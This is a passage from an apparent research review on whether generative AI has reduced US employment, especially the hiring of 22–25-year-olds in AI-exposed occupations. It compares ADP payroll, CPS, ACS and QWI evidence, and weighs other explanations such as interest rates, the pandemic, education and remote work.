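| Dominski and Lee, 2025 version | Changing AI capability | Fell with exposure | Unemployment rose with exposure |
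| Anthropic, 2026 | Recorded Claude use | | No significant difference in unemployment |
| Crane and Soto, 2026 | Coders | Growth slowed | |
| Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026 | AI patents | | Job finding fell most in exposed jobs |
| Kaymak, 2026 | Tasks exposed to AI's capabilities | | Unemployment rose more in exposed jobs |
| Dominski and Lee, 2026 version | Changing AI capability | No significant difference | No significant difference in unemployment |

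The latest data still show no significant difference in total employment between more and less exposed occupations. Dominski and Lee's findings became less negative between versions, but they also changed both the rating and the period, so we can't attribute the change to the extra data. Crane and Soto found a clear slowdown mainly because they studied a much narrower group. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers.

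The choice of outcome explains more of the difference. Job finding had been falling faster in exposed occupations since 2023, so the slowdown was probably under way when the first studies appeared. Those studies mostly measured employment or unemployment, and slower job finding changes both slowly. It also affects few people at first, because only a small share of workers are unemployed in any month.

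The findings on unemployment are harder to reconcile. Anthropic's result and Kaymak's need not conflict, since the rise Kaymak found could be smaller than the 1 point Anthropic could detect. Dominski and Lee's estimate of 0.16 points for each standard deviation implies a gap of only about 0.4 points between the top and bottom quarters. But Eckhardt and Goldschlag found a difference in the opposite direction, which may be due to more recent data, the rating, or both.

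The rating could easily matter that much. Crane and Soto compared the fifth of employment that scores highest on the 2023 LLM rating with the fifth that scores highest for Claude use, and found that only about half of the jobs in either group were also in the other. To separate the effect of newer data from that of the rating, researchers would need to apply one of the 2025 tests, unchanged, to the figures for late 2026.

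### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

In August 2026 Goldman Sachs concluded that official statistics and other data clearly showed AI holding back hiring, but only in a few industries and for certain workers. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that by late October Goldman's analysts also saw the effect outside technology, in finance, telecommunications and administrative services. Goldman's conclusion is compatible with the CPS studies, because a large effect in a few industries can be too small to detect in total employment.

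Goldman also counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month. About 1,200 of them were in October 2026. US employers laid off or discharged about 1% of their workers that month, or roughly 1.6 million people, so Goldman's count included fewer than one in a thousand of that month's layoffs.

Neither figure measures how many jobs AI has removed. A company cutting staff because of poor sales may tell investors that it is becoming more efficient with AI. Another may replace people with software and not mention it. A third may cut jobs to pay for computing equipment, or because its managers expect AI to do the work eventually. Crane and Soto point out that firms may freeze hiring before they see any productivity gains.

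The count also omits jobs that employers never fill. *AI and the Job Market* (Lorica, 2026) notes that a position that never opens appears in neither layoff announcements nor unemployment claims. Companies that adopt AI report few direct layoffs and much more often retrain their staff. According to Irwin and Brown, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US also attribute the shortfall in white-collar employment to people employers never hired. The two organizations estimate that 1.5 million jobs are missing, seven times Goldman's count of layoffs, though AI may not have caused the whole shortfall.

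## Young workers in exposed occupations

When employers leave posts unfilled, they mostly hurt people who don't yet have a job, so any effect of AI on hiring should appear early among young workers. Records from the payroll company ADP are consistent with this. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the others. Government data mostly show a gap in the same direction, but its size varies between datasets.

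### The ADP payroll records

ADP runs payrolls for firms that employ more than 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses only the firms with ADP records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample has 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, all full-time and under 70. Keeping the same firms throughout stops the totals from changing whenever a company joins or leaves ADP, but it also excludes start-ups and firms that closed.

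The sample is large enough to study young people in single occupations. The CPS, by contrast, includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22–25 each month, and its estimates for such groups often jump by 20% or more from one month to the next.

ADP assigns each job title an SOC code. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these codes to match jobs to the GPT-4-generated version of the 2023 LLM rating, then divided occupations into exposure quintiles. The most exposed quintile includes customer service representatives, accountants, software developers and receptionists, and the least exposed includes cleaners, warehouse labourers and home health aides.

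About 30% of the records have no job title. The researchers filled in what they could from the same worker's earlier or later titles and dropped the rest. Employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile fell by 12% when the filled-in records are included and by 8% when they are not.

The sample has very few firms with under ten employees. Compared with the US economy, it overrepresents manufacturers, wholesalers and people in exposed occupations, and underrepresents shops and restaurants. Employment in these firms grew by 6.3% over the period, compared with 3.1% for national payrolls, perhaps because firms that survive for years tend to be growing.

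### Results by age

| Workers | Occupations | Employment change, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | All | about +6% |
| All ages | Most exposed quintile | about +4% |
| 22–25 | All | −2% |
| 22–25 | Two most exposed quintiles | about −11% |
| 22–25 | Three least exposed quintiles | about +10% |
| 35–49 | Two most exposed quintiles | about +10% |

The study's headline figure of 19% is the shortfall in young workers' employment in exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones (1 − 0.89/1.10). It does not mean that 19% of young workers in exposed occupations lost their jobs. Nearly half of the 21-point gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

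Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared employment growth across individual occupations, using a smaller set of firms with records back to 2018. The next table shows growth in the two most exposed quintiles relative to the least exposed one, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Age | Most exposed quintile | Second most exposed quintile |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 (3.6) | −14.5 (4.1) |
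| 26–30 | −4.8 (3.3) | −6.4 (3.2) |
| 31–34 | −1.4 (3.0) | −4.5 (2.8) |
| 35–40 | +0.1 (3.1) | +0.3 (2.6) |
| 41–49 | +3.1 (3.2) | +6.5 (3.0) |
| 50 and over | −0.9 (2.9) | +1.5 (2.7) |

The gap is large for the youngest group, much smaller for people in their late twenties and absent from age 35 onwards. This pattern is evidence against a collapse in demand for everything that, say, accountants do, because employment of older accountants should then have fallen too. The decline is also fairly widespread. Employment of young workers rose in about 60% of occupations in the least exposed quintile but only about 30% of those in the most exposed quintile.

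Young women have done worse than young men, partly because more of them work in exposed occupations. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the study's main results every month, 43.8% of women aged 22–25 are in the most exposed quintile, compared with 32.4% of men. But over the past year young women's employment fell in the least exposed quintile too, by 3.6%, compared with 5.4% in the most exposed, a gap of 1.8 points. Young men's employment fell by 3.1% in the most exposed quintile and rose by 1.1% in the least exposed, a gap of 4.2 points. Something other than exposure must therefore account for much of the recent fall among women.

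### Why the totals barely move

Employment in exposed occupations can grow overall while falling 11% among young workers, because few of the workers are young. In November 2022, people aged 22–25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the dashboard's sample. The two most exposed quintiles accounted for 66% of the jobs, which is possible because each quintile contains a fifth of the occupations, not a fifth of the workers.

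Of every 1,000 jobs, 660 were in the more exposed occupations, and young workers held 74. About 57% of those young workers, or 42, were in the more exposed occupations. An 11% fall reduces that number to 37 or 38. If their employment had grown as fast as that of young workers in less exposed occupations, the number would be 46. The difference is about nine jobs, or 1.3% of the 660 in the more exposed occupations.

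Growth among older workers easily hides a loss of that size, and the loss is far too small for the CPS to detect in total employment. Occupation totals that aren't broken down by age are therefore a poor test of whether AI has reduced hiring of entry-level workers. The totals in ADP's data may be weakening too. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reports that employment in AI-exposed occupations contracted in June 2026, though a single month is weak evidence.

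### Hiring and departures

The number of young workers in an occupation can fall because employers hire fewer or because more of them leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire whenever someone appeared on a firm's payroll who had not been there the month before, and a separation whenever someone disappeared from it. Both rates have fallen since 2022 at all ages. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed quintile as in the least exposed one, whereas a wave of layoffs would have raised them. The difference in employment came from hiring, which fell further in the exposed occupations.

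Less hiring shrinks a narrow age group quickly. If workers are spread evenly over the ages from 22 to 25, about a quarter of them turn 26 and leave the group each year. Employers can therefore shrink the group by hiring fewer graduates, without dismissing anyone. If the people firms did not hire in 2023 never enter these occupations, the gap should gradually move into older age groups. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports muted signs of similar patterns among workers up to 34.

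A general hiring slowdown could produce some of this gap without AI. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people tend to start them at 22 or later, whereas many 22-year-old warehouse workers were hired at 19. When all employers hire less, the number of young workers therefore falls more in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they find a similar divergence in jobs that do not require a degree and among 18–21-year-olds, which suggests that a hiring slowdown is not the whole explanation.

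### Automating and complementary use

The study's most direct evidence about AI comes from how people use Claude. Anthropic classifies a conversation as automating if the user hands over a task, such as formatting a document, or passes error messages back until the code works. It classifies one as complementary if the user refines a draft with Claude, learns something or asks it to check finished work.

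Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested automating, complementary and total AI use together. Among 22–25-year-olds, employment growth was 9.8 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of automating use. The difference was 3.6 points at ages 26–30, and smaller and not distinguishable from zero in older groups. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but was associated with growth about 2.4 points higher at ages 41–49. More recent usage data gave broadly similar results.

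We would expect this pattern if AI replaced beginners and helped experienced staff. However, the classification oddly puts general maintenance and repair workers in the highest group for complementary use, perhaps because householders ask Claude how to fix things. The highest group for automating use includes receptionists, accountants and office supervisors, so the measure may partly identify office work that was already in decline. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same contrast in the CPS. Their estimate is in the same direction, but its margin of error includes zero and it is sensitive to earlier trends.

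### Pay

Pay in the ADP records has changed much less than employment. Average real base pay followed similar paths in more and less exposed occupations at every age. These averages can mislead, because a firm that stops hiring beginners is left with more experienced and better-paid staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, but the difference was not especially large for young workers. Starting pay for young recruits had no obvious link with exposure.

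The records leave out bonuses, commissions, overtime and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so employers may have cut pay in ways that don't appear in the data. Apollo's study found the reverse pattern, but it covered workers of all ages and included manual occupations in its comparison group.

### Why 13%, 16% and 19% are not one series

The study has had three headline figures, which look like a steady deterioration.

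| Version | Data up to | What it compares | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | Most and least exposed quintiles, within firms | 13% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | Most and least exposed quintiles, within firms | 16% |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | Two most exposed quintiles and the other three, without adjustment | 19% |

The two earlier figures come from a regression that compares young workers in the same firm. If a firm cuts its young staff by a tenth in every occupation, none of that drop is counted as an effect of exposure. The latest figure simply compares totals, so it also includes differences between firms that are growing and firms that are not.

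The two earlier percentages also appear slightly too high. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported a decline of 15 log points in November 2025, which is a fall of 14% (1 − e^−0.15). The published 16% matches e^0.15 − 1, the rise that exposed employment would need to catch up.

On the simple measure alone, the shortfall grew from 15% in the July 2025 data to 19% in June 2026. Fortune (2026) also reports that employment among 22–25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell 2.8% in the year to April 2024 and has fallen by more than 4% a year since.

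For the most exposed quintile, the within-firm estimate instead shrank, from −11.7 log points in the August 2025 version to −5.3 in the current data under the same rules for selecting firms. The new estimate is not statistically significant (p = 0.26). The estimate for the second most exposed quintile barely changed, from −10.5 to −12.8. Between versions, the researchers improved how they matched job titles to occupations and began filling in missing titles. A rule that admits more firms gives −6.8 for the most exposed quintile, which is statistically significant but far smaller than the simple gap.

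Much of the simple gap may therefore come from slow growth at the firms that employ many exposed young people, rather than from a change in the kind of young worker each firm wants. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, accept that this sensitivity raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused and whether it extends beyond ADP's clients. The gap also shrinks when they control for education, but not when they control for interest rates or remote work. Exposed and other occupations were already following different trends before ChatGPT.

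### The American Community Survey

The ACS is the best government source for checking the result by age and occupation, although its latest figures are for 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment growth from 2022 to 2024 among 22–25-year-olds in the ADP sample and the ACS. In the ADP sample, employment in the most exposed quintile of occupations grew 13.2 percentage points less than in the least exposed. In the ACS, the difference was −2.2 points (95% confidence interval −5.5 to +1.1). Limiting the ACS to full-time employees, as in the ADP sample, changed the difference to −1.9 points. The next table divides this full-time sample by sector.

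| Sector | Gap in the ACS (95% interval) | Gap in ADP |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −21.3 (−35.3 to −7.2) | −23.1 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −4.9 (−14.2 to +4.3) | −10.9 |
| Leisure and other services | −1.5 (−14.1 to +11.1) | −8.0 |
| Manufacturing, construction and other goods | +5.7 (−2.3 to +13.6) | −3.7 |
| Education, health and public administration | +24.5 (+10.4 to +38.6) | −7.4 |
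| All sectors | −1.9 (−5.9 to +2.0) | −13.2 |

The ADP and ACS data agree closely in professional, information and financial services, which is good evidence that the decline there is not limited to ADP's clients. These services employ 34% of the young workers in the ADP sample but only 22% of those in the ACS. This difference explains little of the overall gap. Reweighting the ADP sectors to match their ACS shares would reduce it only from about 13 points to about 11.

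Most of the disagreement is in education, health and public administration, where the ACS shows young employment falling by 12% in the least exposed quintile and rising by 13% in the most exposed. The new population weights for 2024 account for some of this. In an unweighted count of respondents, the least exposed group grows by 5% and the gap halves to +11.2 points, but exposed employment in the sector still rises. Rapid growth in office work at clinics, like the jump in medical secretaries in OEWS, might be part of the reason. ADP's sample also contains hardly any public administration.

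Across all sectors, counting respondents without applying the survey weights widens the ACS gap for full-time employees from 1.9 to 4.2 points, which is still less than a third of the ADP gap. The 19% shortfall is therefore a poor guide to the size of any national effect. The ACS cannot be used to check what has happened since 2024, when the ADP gap between the most and least exposed quintiles widened to about 20 points.

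### Census Bureau hiring records

The Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) come from administrative records that link workers to their employers. They cover far more people than the household surveys and include hires and separations by age, but they have no data on occupation. Researchers therefore have to rate the AI exposure of whole industries, so a young cleaner at an insurance company counts as exposed.

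In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used these records to follow workers aged 22–24. In the most exposed fifth of industry and state combinations, their employment fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Employment in less exposed industries stayed stable. A handful of sectors dominate the most exposed fifth, but Tucker found the same association between exposure and falling employment within most sectors.

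The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, mostly because the workforce had shrunk. Suppose an industry has 1,000 young workers, 40% of whom leave each year, and hires 400 replacements. If it cuts hiring to 300 a year, the group shrinks until it reaches 750, at which point 300 people leave each year and 300 are hired. The hiring rate is then 40% again, even though the industry employs a quarter fewer young workers.

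Tucker found that hires fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. Few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months, so this timing is weaker evidence of an AI effect than it may seem. Tucker also reports some evidence of earlier shifts around the start of the pandemic. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that the decline in the ADP data becomes statistically significant only in 2024 when the researchers include their broadest set of controls, and other causes probably explain the earlier losses.

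Meng and Chen extended the QWI comparison to the end of 2025 and made a similar one with the CPS up to September 2026. They used the LLM rating to identify the most exposed fifth of industries or occupations. They calculated how far young workers in exposed jobs had fallen behind other young workers, and subtracted the same difference for older workers. The table gives changes since 2022 in log points.

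| Group | QWI, industries | CPS, occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed | −14.3 | +0.2 |
| Young, other | +8.2 | +7.9 |
| Older, exposed | +2.3 | +8.6 |
| Older, other | +6.9 | +3.6 |
| Young workers' relative change | −17.8 (standard error 4.6) | −12.7 (5.6) |

Both sources show a relative decline, but only the QWI show an absolute one. In the CPS, the number of young people in exposed occupations hardly changed while other groups grew. The CPS estimate is also sensitive to the period, weighting and exposure rating used. It was only −1.8 for the period up to June 2025, and the later estimate shrinks to −2.0 if every combination of occupation, state and month counts equally. With an exposure rating based on Claude use, it is −7.6 but not statistically significant.

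Meng and Chen also found that the contribution of reduced hiring depends on whether one counts jobs that start and end within the same quarter. Such a job adds one hire and one separation but no employment at the end of the quarter. Hiring and separations together lowered young workers' relative employment by 23.7 log points. Reduced hiring accounts for 14.8 of those points if these short jobs are left out, but only 4.6 if they are included, with separations accounting for the other 19.1. The ADP records are therefore stronger evidence than the QWI that employers are hiring fewer people rather than losing more.

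When they applied the same industry ratings to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and the years after them, they found that young workers' relative employment fell by 16.8 and 19.3 log points, about as much as recently. This is their hardest finding to reconcile with an AI explanation, because language models cannot have caused either earlier fall. In both earlier periods, though, exposed employment also fell among older workers, whereas recently it has held steady.

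### Is the divide about exposure or about age?

If AI is keeping young people out of exposed jobs, it should be hurting young graduates more than those without degrees, since graduates are much more likely to work in them. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* tested this with CPS data for 22–27-year-olds. On a combined exposure scale where the average occupation scores 0, young graduates averaged 1.00 and young people without degrees −0.61. Yet unemployment had risen by similar amounts in both groups over the previous two to three years. In a companion post, the institute names a low hiring rate as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties.

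The institute also points out that 85% of young graduates work in broad occupational groups that have grown since 2023. This is weaker evidence, because the growth figures cover workers of all ages. In the ADP records, employment in exposed occupations grew overall but fell among the youngest workers.

Adam Ozimek and Nathan Goldschlag object to using unemployment rates at all. In the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs*, they show that many young people without degrees had stopped looking for work, so the unemployment figures didn't count them. The share of all 22–25-year-olds with a job avoids this problem. It had fallen for young people with and without degrees, and slightly more for those without, even when the researchers left out students. They conclude that the puzzle is why young people in general are falling behind. AI could replace some workers without degrees,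 such as call-centre and data-entry staff, but those two groups make up less than 3% of employed people that age.

Counting only those two occupations understates how many non-graduates are exposed. Receptionists, bank tellers and general office clerks are also in the most exposed quintile. According to the Economic Policy Institute, 11.8% of young workers without degrees are in office and administrative support, compared with 9.9% of young graduates. In the ADP records, among occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment grew in the least exposed and fell in the most exposed, and the gap extended to workers aged 30. A reader of Ozimek and Goldschlag's article suggested that graduates who cannot get exposed jobs may also take work that people without degrees would have done.

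The objection is harder to answer for graduates. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers in the ADP sample fell overall, with little difference between more and less exposed occupations. Whatever is reducing the hiring of young graduates seems to affect both groups of occupations.

Few of the young people missing from exposed occupations seem to be out of work. Meng and Chen calculate that 72.3% of 22–25-year-olds had a job in the first ten months of 2022 and 72.0% between July 2025 and September 2026. In the ADP firms, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses. Unemployment may therefore harm young workers less than missing out on training and promotion by starting in other occupations. None of these studies measures those missed opportunities.

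## Explanations other than AI

Interest rates, the pandemic, the job market for graduates and remote work all changed around the time generative AI arrived, and each could have reduced hiring in exposed occupations. In the ADP payroll records, controlling for education roughly halves the gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations. Controlling for interest rates and remote work barely changes the gap, though there are good reasons to doubt that these controls capture the full effects of either.

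A control compares occupations that are alike in some respect other than AI exposure, such as the share of workers with degrees. The table shows how employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile grew relative to the least exposed from November 2022 to June 2026, in percentage points with standard errors in brackets. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated the figures separately for firms with records back to 2018 and back to 2021.

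| Control | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Remote work offered in job advertisements | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Whether the work can be done from home | −17.3 (4.0) | −17.1 (3.7) |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| Interest rates, graduates and remote-work advertisements | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

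### A decline that began before ChatGPT

If language models caused the decline, it should not have started before employers had them. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, checked this with state unemployment claims from January 2015 to October 2025. For each of 22 major occupational groups, they calculated unemployment risk, the share of workers receiving unemployment benefits. They then compared the groups by average score on the 2023 LLM rating, which ranges from 0.07 for construction to 0.74 for computing and mathematics.

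Unemployment risk is normally much lower in exposed groups than in less exposed ones, and the difference grew during the pandemic, when office staff could work from home. The difference shrank sharply from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters of 2023–25. Risk in the most exposed groups began to rise months before ChatGPT's release, then levelled off even though AI was spreading and improving. Frank and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured exposure with the Felten index and scores based on Claude use.

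Part of this rise was a return to normal, because risk was exceptionally low in early 2022, when employers were competing for staff. Since ChatGPT's release, it has been close to its pre-pandemic level. The levelling off is weaker evidence against an effect of AI than it looks, because claims record people who have lost a job. If employers use AI to avoid hiring beginners, claims need not rise, and graduates looking for a first job usually cannot claim.

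Frank and colleagues also ran a statistical test for sudden changes. All five exposure quintiles had breaks in April 2020, April 2021 and April 2022, and the three most exposed had another between April and June 2023, when risk flattened or fell. The test required at least 12 months between breaks, and most of the breaks since 2020 are exactly 12 months apart, so the rule may have determined some of the dates.

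The researchers used LinkedIn profiles to study new graduates. The classes of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to start in the most exposed jobs, and this shortfall began before ChatGPT's launch. They were also under-represented in well-paid jobs generally, and neither shortfall changed abruptly when ChatGPT launched. This suggests that the market for new graduates was weakening broadly.

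Job advertisements show a similar sequence. In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), the Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet analyse 238 million US advertisements collected by the data company Lightcast. They report that advertising for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell steeply for the rest of that year. Within those occupations, advertisements for junior and senior posts fell roughly in parallel. If AI had been replacing beginners, junior advertisements should have fallen more. According to Frank and colleagues, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York report both patterns too in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), published in Liberty Street Economics.

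Iscenko and Curto Millet add that firms could not have reorganised quickly enough for AI to explain the early losses. Among young software engineers and customer service workers, nearly half of the fall in employment reported in the 2025 ADP study had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not offer a version of ChatGPT for companies until that August. Even in the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 6% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI to produce goods or services.

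The argument is persuasive for 2022 and early 2023 but explains little of why hiring stayed low afterwards. In their reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that other factors played a part early on, but they see a separate decline from 2024 in comparisons within firms. Those comparisons have since given weaker results.

### Interest rates

Higher interest rates make borrowing more expensive and reduce the present value of future profits, so firms postpone expansion and hire fewer people. The effect could easily be larger in exposed occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet calculate that about 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed. Job advertisements also fell more for exposed occupations than for less exposed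 ones in early 2020, when generative AI cannot have been the cause.

Frank and colleagues tested this explanation by letting the effect of exposure on unemployment risk vary with the Federal Reserve's interest rate. In simplified form, their regression is

log₁₀(risk) = a × exposure + b × rate + c × (exposure × rate) + d × (exposure × after ChatGPT) + other terms.

If c is positive, the usual advantage of exposed occupations shrinks as interest rates rise. In the version without the ChatGPT terms, a is −0.467 and c is 0.075. At an interest rate of zero, risk in a fully exposed occupation is 66% lower than in an unexposed one, since 10^−0.467 is 0.34. At a rate of 5%, the exponent is −0.467 + 5 × 0.075, or −0.092, and risk is only 19% lower.

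When Frank and colleagues left out the exposure–rate term, d was 0.261 and highly significant, which would mean that risk rose by 82% in a fully exposed occupation relative to an unexposed one after ChatGPT's release. When they put the term back, d fell to −0.110 and was no longer significant. The post-ChatGPT exposure terms then explained less than an extra 0.1% of the variation in risk.

A researcher who ignores interest rates could therefore mistake their effect for AI's. The reverse mistake is also possible, because rates were high for almost the whole period after ChatGPT's release and low for most of the period before it. In the data, the Federal Reserve's rate exceeded 3% in only two months before the release. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that this timing makes the effects of AI and interest rates hard to separate, and they do not claim that interest rates caused the change.

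Interest rates were near zero during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021, when manual workers were far more likely than office staff to be on benefits. The regression has no separate term for the pandemic, so some of the estimated effect of low rates may be the effect of closed restaurants and building sites.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled more directly for sensitivity to interest rates, using estimates by Zens, Böck and Zörner of how strongly employment in different occupations responded to past changes in monetary policy. On this measure, AI-exposed occupations are on average less sensitive than others, partly because construction is very sensitive and has little exposure to AI. Controlling for sensitivity changes the gap among young workers only from −17.9 to −17.8 points. Exposed occupations also did worse when the researchers looked separately at occupations with high and low sensitivity.

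That tiny change is less conclusive than it looks. The sensitivity estimates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect goods industries, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge, and they do not separate workers by age. Technology and consulting firms may have reacted to the steep rate increases of 2022 in ways that earlier data on construction and manufacturing cannot predict. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same research to support their own case, because it found that workers with easily automated tasks suffer more when rates rise, but those tasks may not be the ones that language models can do.

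Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that the gap kept growing after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall. This is a reasonable objection, but a narrow age group can keep shrinking long after hiring has stopped falling. Suppose an occupation hires 100 people aged 22 every year and all of them stay, so it has 400 workers aged 22–25. If it cuts hiring to 80 a year in 2022 and keeps it there, the group shrinks by 20 a year until it reaches 320 in 2025.

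| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers aged 22–25 | 400 | 380 | 360 | 340 | 320 | 320 |

In this example, a single cut in hiring in 2022 produces a decline that lasts until 2026. The growing gap could therefore reflect a cut that employers made in 2022 and never reversed, provided they cut hiring more deeply in exposed occupations. If the gap kept widening well into 2027, it would be much harder to attribute to the original rise in interest rates.

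Sweden offers a partial check on the US evidence, because its central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Researchers writing in ProMarket compared the timing of the two events with job advertisements on the public employment service's website and found little evidence that ChatGPT caused the decline in advertisements. As in the United States, the short gap between the two events makes their effects hard to separate.

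### The pandemic boom and its reversal

In the ADP data, young workers' relative employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen by more than it rose during the pandemic. Among 22–25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed quintile rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020. Much of this rise probably reflects job losses in less exposed occupations, since in-person work collapsed that spring. Relative employment then fell by about 30 points. It was back at its 2018–19 level by around November 2022, and then fell about 17 points below it.

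A return to the old balance between office and manual work can therefore explain the first part of the fall but not the second. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a simple reversal should have ended in late 2022. The further fall after that is good evidence against the simplest pandemic explanation. This matters for any study that starts in 2020 or 2021, when exposed occupations were unusually far ahead.

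It does not rule out an overcorrection. Employers that hired too many graduates in 2021 might have hired unusually few for several years. But if the extra recruits had stayed, they would have been in their late twenties by 2026, and employment at ages 26–30 should have grown faster in exposed occupations. It grew about 5 points more slowly in the most exposed quintile, although that difference could be due to chance. An overcorrection therefore fits the data only if many of the extra recruits also left exposed occupations.

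The 2018–19 baseline is also short. Gan found that exposed white-collar occupations had been growing more slowly since 2012, and two years of payroll data are too few to show whether employment of young workers was following a similar trend. Even a clear break from the baseline after 2022 could be the result of AI or of anything else new that affected young office workers.

The technology industry had its own boom, and job advertisements for software developers peaked in early 2022. The reversal of that boom does not appear to explain most of the ADP result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their estimate for young workers hardly changed when they excluded computer occupations and was only slightly smaller when they excluded technology firms. Excess hiring in software may account for much of what happened to young developers, but not for similar losses among receptionists and accountants.

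### Education

Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so anything that reduces demand for young graduates will look like an effect of AI exposure. Schools and universities taught remotely during the pandemic, and people who graduated afterwards may have been less prepared. Employers may also have wanted fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI or to the education graduates received.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of workers in each occupation who had degrees in 2017. This moved the estimate for young workers from −17.9 to −9.1 points, the largest change from any single control. The new estimate has a standard error of 5.3, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −19.5 to +1.3, which includes both no gap and a gap as large as the original.

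The uncertainty arises because exposure and education are so closely correlated. No occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35% graduates, so occupations such as accountancy or law have no unexposed counterparts. The regression has to estimate the effect of exposure from the limited range of education levels at which more and less exposed occupations can be compared.

Which estimate is better depends on why the graduate share matters. If poor schooling or a surplus of graduates caused the decline, the graduate share is a confounder, meaning a separate cause that happens to go with AI exposure. Controlling for it then correctly removes its effect, and −9 is the better estimate. But language models are especially good at using written knowledge, which is also what universities mainly teach. If AI reduces the demand for such knowledge, the graduate share is itself a measure of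 AI exposure. Controlling for it would then remove part of AI's effect, so −18 is the better estimate.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore present the two estimates as a range. The gap also appears in occupations with few graduates, so worse education is not the whole explanation. However, the gap is small in occupations where most workers have degrees.

Frank and colleagues matched 3 million course syllabuses to O*NET tasks to estimate how much of each graduate's education covered work that language models can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more of this coursework found their first jobs slightly faster and earned slightly more. If AI were making such knowledge worthless, these graduates should have done worse.

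This is only weak evidence against AI as a channel, because the associations are tiny (about 0.02 standard deviations or less), the syllabuses date from 2017 or earlier, and students choose what to study. The same study also contains some evidence for AI as a channel, since the pay advantage associated with an exposed first job shrank by about 70% after ChatGPT's release, as we would expect if demand for these workers had weakened.

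### Remote work

Beginners learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues. If remote work makes beginners slower to train and supervise, employers have a reason to recruit people who already know the job. Occupations more exposed to remote work also tend to be more exposed to generative AI, with a rank correlation of 0.77 in *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026). Software developers rank near the top for both, and electricians near the bottom.

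Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They first tested the two kinds of exposure separately. A difference of two standard deviations in either predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points by 2025 in the share of hires going to junior staff, and a fall of about 3 points in the share of advertisements asking for three years' experience or less.

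When Lambert and Schindler tested remote work and AI together, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI mostly disappeared. In a comparison of detailed occupations within states, the estimate for remote work shrank from −1.69 to −1.42 points per standard deviation, and the estimate for AI shrank from −1.34 to −0.41. They also compared firms and regions with similar mixes of occupations, and found that those that advertised more remote work in 2021–22 later hired fewer juniors.

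The fall in advertisements for inexperienced staff seems to contradict the findings of Iscenko and Curto Millet, who used data from the same company. But they used a classification of posts as junior or senior, whereas Lambert and Schindler used the experience required. If an employer advertises for a "junior analyst" with four years' experience, the post could count as junior in one study but not the other.

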